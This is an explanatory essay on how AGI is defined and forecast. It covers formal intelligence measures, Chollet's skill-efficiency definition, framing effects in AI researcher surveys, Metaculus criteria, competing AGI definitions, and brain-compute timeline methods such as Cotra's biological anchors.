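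Legg and Hutter knew about this problem, but expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that without a restriction on the machine, the ranking can change completely. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine used to define it. Choosing a different machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or bring the score of any behaviour a computer could carry out arbitrarily close to the maximum.

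The result depends on choosing a machine that gives a huge weight to one peculiar environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a favoured policy, such as always pressing the left button, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Agents that follow the policy do well, and the rest lose nearly all their reward. An AIXI designed around these weights would keep to the policy as long as it expected even a modest reward, so it would never find out whether the penalty was real.

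These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter don't claim that anyone would choose one in practice. But nobody has found an accepted rule that excludes them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only machines that are easy to imitate on some standard machine, but notes that someone must then choose the standard. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". The ranking of two systems with different strengths depends on a judgement about which environments matter, as it does with any average of test scores.

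Legg and Hutter's equation defines intelligence as a single number, but agents with the same score can have quite different abilities, and a rising score doesn't show that a particular ability, such as bookkeeping, has improved. To predict particular abilities from the score, a forecaster would have to assume that abilities grow together, which Legg and Hutter did not claim.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

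Some critics say that a universal intelligence is mathematically impossible. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for optimisation in 1997. According to these theorems, all methods perform the same when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem equally likely.

A small example shows why. A hidden rule gives each of three objects the value 0 or 1, so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees two of the values and guesses the third. Whatever it sees, two rules fit, one that gives the third object a 0 and one that gives it a 1. Averaged over all eight rules, a learner that expects patterns to continue is right half the time, and so is one that expects them to break.

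So a learner can do better than chance only by assuming that some problems are more likely than others. This assumption is safe in our world, because objects that fall today will also fall tomorrow. Legg and Hutter reply to critics that the theorems don't apply to their measure, since it gives more weight to simple environments. Chollet accepts the theorems and says they explain why people learn so well. He thinks we are born with assumptions about objects, other agents, small numbers and space, and that these happen to suit the problems we meet.

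A newer paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), uses the theorems more aggressively. Its co-authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist. The paper argues that a system with limited energy can't be good at an unlimited number of tasks, because the energy available for each task shrinks towards zero. This argument works if each task needs its own share of energy. But if learning arithmetic also helps with bookkeeping and physics, the same energy improves several skills. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks can help when they have a common structure and hurt when they compete. Experiments are needed to find out how much the useful tasks have in common, because this can't be derived from the theorems.

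### Chollet's alternative

Chollet thinks researchers have been wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks. Developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data, so the resulting score is little evidence of how the system will handle something new. His example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win. It had also learned only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

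He proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, the contribution of each task is:

value of the task × required skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution that the system had before training, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training. Difficulty is how much of the solution the system still has to work out beyond its priors and what would have been enough for the training examples. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. The full formula averages over possible courses of training, weighted by their probability, and then over tasks.

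Suppose two systems learn a card game to the same standard. The difficulty is 0.6 for both, and both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs 0.2 of experience and the other needs 0.5. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the fast learner a score of 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and the slow learner a score of 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, though they now play equally well. Deep Blue would score almost zero for chess because its programmers had supplied most of the solution.

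Legg and Hutter would object to part of this. Their measure already favours fast learners, which start collecting rewards sooner, but it does not penalise built-in knowledge. They say they would count an agent as intelligent even if it relied on an absurdly large table of ready-made answers, as long as it succeeded in enough environments. An employer who wants the accounts done this year might agree with them, but Chollet's measure is more useful if she expects the job to keep changing.

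*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports Chollet's definition but questions whether everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it. Chollet also built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that need only basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes, and later ARC-AGI benchmarks grew out of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark might measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. In addition, Chollet was writing in 2019, when the leading examples were game-playing programs such as OpenAI Five. Developers don't train language models for a single game, so OpenAI Five is weak evidence about how well today's models generalise.

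Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's formula produces a single number that nobody can calculate exactly, because it relies on shortest programs. But it applies only to a stated range of tasks, each with a stated value. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds, and says that AGI in an absolute sense is not a coherent goal.

### Whether people are general

Chollet also says that people are general "only in a limited sense". They can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when looking for the longest, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions and less well in three, and are effectively helpless in four.

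Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that human intelligence is general "in any meaningful way". They see people as specialists in whatever helped their ancestors survive, who feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. They argue that he is bad at chess compared with ordinary computer programs, and that we call him good only because other people are worse. The example shows that machines play chess better than people do, but it doesn't show how broad human intelligence is. Carlsen still learned a game that evolution had not prepared him for.

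The dispute was public before the paper appeared. In December 2025, after LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", The Decoder reported. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". He argued, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. LeCun and his co-authors answered that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

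They are right that humans can learn only a tiny share of all possible tasks, but the same is true of machines. There are about 10^315,653 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of 20 on-off switches. Most have no pattern, so storing one takes a table with about a million entries. No computer could learn more than a tiny share of them, and nobody would want it to. Hassabis's sense of "general" has the opposite fault of being too loose. It ignores practical limits, so it would include a brain that needed ten thousand years to learn surgery.

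So the disagreement depends largely on what each person means by "general".

| Whose version | What being general would require | Are people general in this sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Doing every job now, without further training | No |
| Chollet | Learning efficiently at every conceivable task | No, though people learn far more than they evolved to do |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Adapting to any computable task, to a high level, with limited resources | No, and no machine could be |
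| Hassabis | Learning any computable task, given unlimited time, memory and data | Perhaps, but the requirement excludes very little |

Sutskever's version matters most for forecasts, because a system that can learn every job may exist well before one that has mastered them all. The claim that people are specialists gives no reason to expect human-level AI later, since a machine that replaces people needs only the same limited range of abilities. LeCun and Hassabis don't differ much about existing systems either. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it.

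## How the definition of AGI changes the forecast date

The date a forecaster predicts for AGI depends partly on how they define it. Surveys of AI researchers best measure this effect, because the organisers ask randomly chosen groups differently worded questions.

### Every task or every job

Katja Grace, who found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's study, has surveyed AI researchers several times with colleagues at AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes their October 2023 survey. They emailed people who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

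For one question, 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, which the survey defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

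Another question, which 774 people answered, was about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job too, or very nearly. Both questions were explicitly about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Yet the forecast date for all jobs was 69 years later than the date for all tasks.

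Grace and her colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a world war or a long ban on AI research would therefore give a later date for the full automation of jobs. But this would explain the whole gap only if researchers thought disruption was likely enough to keep the chance of full automation below 50% for more than ninety years.

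The run-up to the question may have mattered more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go, so they came to the main question with the slowest job in mind. Someone asked about "every task" without this preparation may picture a typical task instead. A researcher who expects machines to do most work in 20 years but childcare in 90 could give either number, depending on what came to mind. (The respondents' most common suggestions for the last occupations were in computing and mathematics, which includes their own.)

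Other answers in the same survey also suggest that respondents did not take "every task" literally. They gave machines a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by 2050. But mathematicians work on these problems for a living, so machines that outperform human workers at every task in 2047 should already be able to solve one. An earlier survey provides similar evidence. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* asked researchers a looser question, about machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2060, almost exactly the date that other researchers gave for *every* task in 2016 and 2022.

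Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people misread the question about jobs. They may have thought that it included physical work and the other question did not, or that it asked when employers would replace their staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, makes the second mistake. It states that full automation of labour requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, but the question does not require deployment. Language models drafted most of the review and human researchers checked it.

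### Asking for a year or a probability

The survey team also varied the form of the question while keeping the definition of HLMI the same. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the first group's forecast, the chance reached 50% after 17 years, in about 2040. In the second group's, it took 34 years, until about 2057, although a consistent person would give the same forecast either way. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups' answers with equal weight.

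Grace and colleagues say they do not know which form is more accurate. The answers may differ because people hesitate to put a probability above 50% on anything so dramatic, whereas people asked for the year when the probability reaches 50% have to name one, however unsure they feel.

So two equally reasonable ways of asking produced dates 17 years apart. That gap is larger than the survey's headline change, which moved the HLMI date 13 years closer than in 2022. The change is still informative because the organisers asked nearly the same questions, in the same two forms, each time. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results of the first three surveys. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives those of the fourth, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

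| Survey taken in | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which describes the first survey, already noted that forecasts for full automation were "much later" than those for HLMI. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. It is hard to think of any news about AI that should have had both effects, so the dates for full automation are probably very noisy.

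Grace and colleagues estimated a date in a third way. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and extended that rate. The median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that people gave for HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation. This estimate is for a typical area of AI, and the last areas would take longer. Its closeness to the HLMI forecast fits the suspicion that people who gave a date for HLMI were mostly thinking about typical work.

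The December 2024 survey had a lower response rate, 10% of 19,874 invitations. The organisers analysed 1,580 responses after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less in the venues where the organisers find people to invite. The results were published 21 months after the survey, so the 2042 forecast predates the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

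### Questions with written rules

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, tries to avoid these misreadings by publishing rules for deciding when an event has happened. It has two long-running questions about general AI. For the "weakly general" one, a single system must do four things:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest, used for its silver award;
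- get at least 90% on sentences that test whether the reader knows what a pronoun refers to;
- match the top quarter of candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The question about the "first general AI system" has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine and can send it pictures and sound. It must also average 90% on a broad exam of academic knowledge, solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from its instructions.

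On 26 July 2026 the median forecasts on Metaculus were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. Forecasters apparently think the robot and the harder tests add about four years. But a system could satisfy either set of rules without being able to do any job from start to finish. The rules are precise because the question writers chose things that are easy to check, but the result can still depend on a detail that people outside a company can't easily confirm, such as how many SAT papers were in a model's training data.

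The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) expects it in 2047.

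The headline "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

The 2050 date is about eighteen years later than the one on Metaculus, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of wording as the survey experiments do. The two dates came from different people, who may disagree about AI as well as about the definition.

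The institute also asked its experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and everyone else something slower would answer 23%, while thinking that "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote. The institute corrected the wording in its report and in the post *Introducing LEAP*. Its AGI question also depends on what the panelists will agree on, so the 2050 date is partly a forecast of how experts will use the term.

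### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition later mattered to the company's contract with Microsoft, but it doesn't specify how to count the work. Counting by hours, wages or number of occupations would give different answers. The work itself also changes. In 1800 most people farmed, and machines have long outperformed people at most of what those farmers did, but those machines aren't AGI. The 2019 survey avoided this problem by fixing a list of tasks and comparing machines with the people doing them in 2019.

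Altman raised the same difficulty in August 2025, when he told CNBC that AGI is "not a super useful term", partly because the nature of work keeps changing, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI or human level AI is not a* (2025). He said that what matters is the continuing exponential growth in what models can do. But anyone who wants to plot that growth must still decide which abilities to count.

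*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale that rates a system's breadth and performance separately. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this scale, Deep Blue is virtuoso but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only emerging. The paper found no general system that was competent, the level it considered closest to what most people had meant by AGI. A forecaster who uses this scale at least has to say which level the date is for. But the paper doesn't specify which tasks a system must perform to count as general, except that they must be non-physical and include learning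 new skills.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It proposes scoring AI systems on ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, worth ten points each. The list comes from the hierarchy that psychologists use to organise human mental tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information after a conversation ends.

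The total score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and would reach 100 in early 2029 if it kept rising at that rate. But both models scored zero for memory storage, so a straight line through those two scores stays at zero. The paper warns that a later system could score 90 while forgetting everything it learned on the job. The equal weights are a choice, as were the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure, and an employer might give lasting memory more than a tenth of the total.

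| Definition | Standard | Range | Must the system keep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Better and cheaper than human workers | Every task | Only if the tasks need it |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans | Most economically valuable work | Only if the work needs it |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Median skilled adult | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes, it must be able to learn new skills |
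| Hendrycks and co-authors | Well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | For full marks, yes, but a system with no lasting memory could score 90 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Only if the occupations need it |

None of these quite matches Sutskever's eager fifteen-year-old, who would do badly on the institute's test on his first day at work.

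### The claims of September 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman went further than his remark about an "AGI era", saying people might look back on this as the time when someone created AGI. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

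The AGI Society, the association behind the AGI conferences, therefore compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the years. Several need a body, including one suggested by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. For newer tests it lists OpenAI's own figures, which give Astra 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on operating a computer and 41.4% on automating office processes. The tests differ in difficulty, so these scores aren't directly comparable, but the last one shows that Astra still fails many office tasks. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, though the organisation that runs it cautions against treating that as proof of AGI.

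Days later OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems that the researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected to take about 27 years. If independent checks confirm the proof, it will be strong evidence that those forecasts underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics. It would be weaker evidence about Astra, because a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

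The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang with ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus said that doing eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a Nobel-level discovery. Hardly any human could do eight, so a system that fails the test might still match people. The test is better suited to detecting a system well beyond human ability.

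Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. He wants one that learns much better than a person after reading far less, which, too, is more than we ask of people. Benjamin Todd used a simpler standard in *Do we already have AGI?*. He asked whether an employer would prefer an AI model from early 2026 to a person for almost any job, and thought the answer was clearly no.

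Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago. He separates generality from the level of intelligence, much as *Levels of AGI* does. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow. In his view, the first large language models were barely articulate but already general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Brockman's forecast was too late by this definition but too early by Todd's.

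Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because researchers given the same definition also gave very different answers. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews defined AGI for 103 AI researchers as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. More than half said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and may not be typical, and respondents may have interpreted "a wide range" differently.

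### Whether the concept is too vague to use

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a cloud in *The term AGI is almost useless*. When AI was far from every definition, the term pointed in a clear enough direction. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others. She argues that AI might have met the definitions at roughly the same time if all its abilities had improved together. Because it is expert at some things and poor at others, it may meet them many years apart.

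AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that if AGI were such a momentous event, everyone should be able to tell when someone had built it. It concludes that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. The premise is doubtful, because historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, even though it changed almost everything. The argument is stronger against the idea that AGI would change everything in a single day.

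Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, answers people who call the concept of AGI incoherent by arguing that any vague destination looks clear from far away and blurred from close by. A driver who sets out from Edinburgh for London knows where she is going. Near the end, she could say she has arrived when she reaches the ring road, the first Underground station or Trafalgar Square. Her passengers may argue about which one counts, but that doesn't mean they took the wrong road, and they are more likely to argue about it when they are nearly there.

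Irving is right that a concept can have blurred edges and still be coherent, and Toner's cloud is compatible with that. But her practical complaint still holds. The driver's three places are at most an hour or two apart, while the forecast dates for weak and strong general AI on Metaculus are four years apart, and those for "every task" and "every job" in the latest survey of researchers are 56 years apart. Someone deciding whether to train as a radiologist needs to know which definition a forecast uses.

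Toner suggests naming the event that matters, such as AI that can do all AI research by itself, or AI that is as adaptable as people. The second is close to what Sutskever has in mind. Grace and colleagues included a few tasks related to adaptability among their 39, such as beating beginners at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Their respondents thought AI would more likely than not be able to do this within ten years.

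## Forecasts based on computing power and the brain

Some forecasters have tried to avoid the problem of defining AGI by using the human brain, the one general intelligence that already exists, as their target. They estimate how much computing a brain does, then use the falling price of computing to project when engineers will be able to afford as much.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job.

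1. The optic nerve carries about a million signals from the retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. A computer that matches the retina must therefore carry out a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
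3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing for its size, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, Kasparov would have to be applying about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec found plausible. The check is weak, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too. In an earlier estimate, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got a figure a tenth as large.

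Moravec predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. He based his forecast on machines at that price because, although the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that speed, they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he doubted that anyone would use one to do a single person's work. A machine with 200 MIPS, for example, would need about 19 doublings. From 1998, that would take until about 2026 if speed doubled every 18 months, as it did in the 1980s, or until 2017 if it doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was doing by 1998.

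Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly right. The RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold for about $1,600 in 2022, does about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though these aren't quite the same as the instructions in his forecast. But even a fast computer has to be programmed or trained before it is useful. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, then copy the results into each robot. He didn't estimate how much calculation the training would take.

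In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. The result, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in about 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, a date he has kept to ever since. If computers double in speed every year, a 200-fold disagreement about the brain changes the date when they match it by only about eight years.

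Shane Legg read Kurzweil's book and also expected growth in computing to bring AGI within a few decades. Around 2010 he wrote on his blog that 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AGI, and that the average of his probability distribution was 2028. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Kurzweil and Legg chose these dates long before anyone had built a large language model, so they weren't responding to recent excitement about chatbots.

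### The six biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when to expect human-level AI. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the total compute needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020, which Moravec had left out. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as AI that would raise economic growth from 3% a year to roughly 30%.

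She estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. She then looked for quantities in biology that might resemble the amount of computation needed for training, and called them anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. Reaching full productivity takes about 32 years, or a billion seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second the total is 10^24 FLOP. This was only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. Cotra multiplied the total by 1,000, partly because machines learn from far more data than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. She also thought babies might be born with useful assumptions about faces, objects and language.

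The evolution anchor is the computing done by all animals that ever had neurons. Such animals have existed for about 600 million years, or 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each did about 10^4 FLOP a second, as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

For the other four anchors, she combined the computing power of a brain with a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments on how much data neural networks need:

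training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the compute the model uses for each second of experience.
- H is the effective horizon in seconds. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines this as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants, about 1,700 and 0.8. Together, K × P^α is the number of horizons' worth of experience that the model needs.

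Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model with 3 billion parameters that ran at 10^11 FLOP per second, making it larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's. Training it would take about 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or 6.5 × 10^10, hour-long sessions. The total computation would be 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost roughly $200 million in 2020.

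For a transformative model she assumed about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, and about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She was most uncertain about the horizon. A customer service system might learn from exchanges of a few minutes or less. But she thought a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would have to take on any job and keep up with new research. Standard training methods learned far less efficiently, so developers would have to train a model to learn well, as natural selection had done with animals. It might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learned better. Sutskever later also emphasized learning on the job.

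Cotra also took seriously the opposite view, that learning to predict text might give a model concepts that carried over to most other skills with little further training. A horizon of seconds would then be enough. She wrote that differing intuitions about this seemed to be an important reason people disagreed about dates. To cover the possibilities, she used short, medium and long horizons as three separate anchors.

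The genome anchor keeps a horizon of years but replaces the parameter count with the human genome's 750 million bytes. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes, which is much easier than searching among whole brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing by one brain up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
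| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Bytes in the human genome, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing by all animals with neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

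The weights are Cotra's own judgement of how likely each anchor is to be right. She also reduced the probability of very low requirements, reasoning that if a few million dollars of compute could transform the economy, some company would already have done it. This adjustment raised the median for the lifetime anchor from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

### From a requirement to a date

A training run becomes affordable as computing gets cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms get the same result from less compute. The effects of these three trends multiply, so it is easier to count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which can be added.

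Suppose a system would take 10^32 FLOP to train and the largest training run so far used 10^23, a gap of nine orders of magnitude. If the three trends together add half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold growth, closing the gap takes 18 years, and a forecast made in 2020 would give 2038. If they add a whole order a year, it takes nine years, and the forecast would be 2029. Raising the requirement a hundredfold would add four years to the first forecast and two to the second, so an error in the growth rate can matter more than a large error in the brain-based estimate of the requirement.

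Cotra assumed that from 2025 onwards the price of compute would halve every two and a half years (0.12 orders of magnitude a year), spending on the largest training run would double every two years (0.15), and, for the short-horizon and genome anchors, better algorithms would halve the compute required every three years (0.10). Together these give growth of about 0.37 orders of magnitude a year. She expected faster growth before 2025, with the cost of the largest run rising from about $1 million for AlphaStar to $1 billion. Growth would eventually slow, because she capped spending at 1% of the output of the largest economy and limited how far algorithms could improve.

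Combining all this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's best guess for 2036 was 18%, but *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists 2% under her conservative assumptions and 45% under her aggressive ones. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes that 2052 is strictly the year by which the training run becomes affordable, and someone would still have to carry it out.

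Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median twelve years earlier, to about 2040. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She made the change partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast and she had become more hopeful about training on short horizons. She had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, so part of the change did not come from news about AI.

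### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejected the method in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. His main objection was that the resources a brain consumes are a poor guide to what an engineered system will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects computers to match people as soon as they run on 20 watts. Birds and aeroplanes use energy in very different ways, and an engineer could not have predicted the first aeroplane from how much a bird eats.

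He also argued that the compute requirement depends on what researchers know. With poor methods, even unlimited compute might not be enough, while a good idea could reduce the requirement enormously. Anyone who could say exactly how much compute AGI takes would already know how to build it. If existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, he expected researchers to find better ones first. Cotra's median estimate put AGI 32 years away, and he was exasperated by biology-based forecasts of this kind. In Astral Codex Ten's paraphrase, he says that someone will publish another one putting AGI 30 years away just two years before the world ends.

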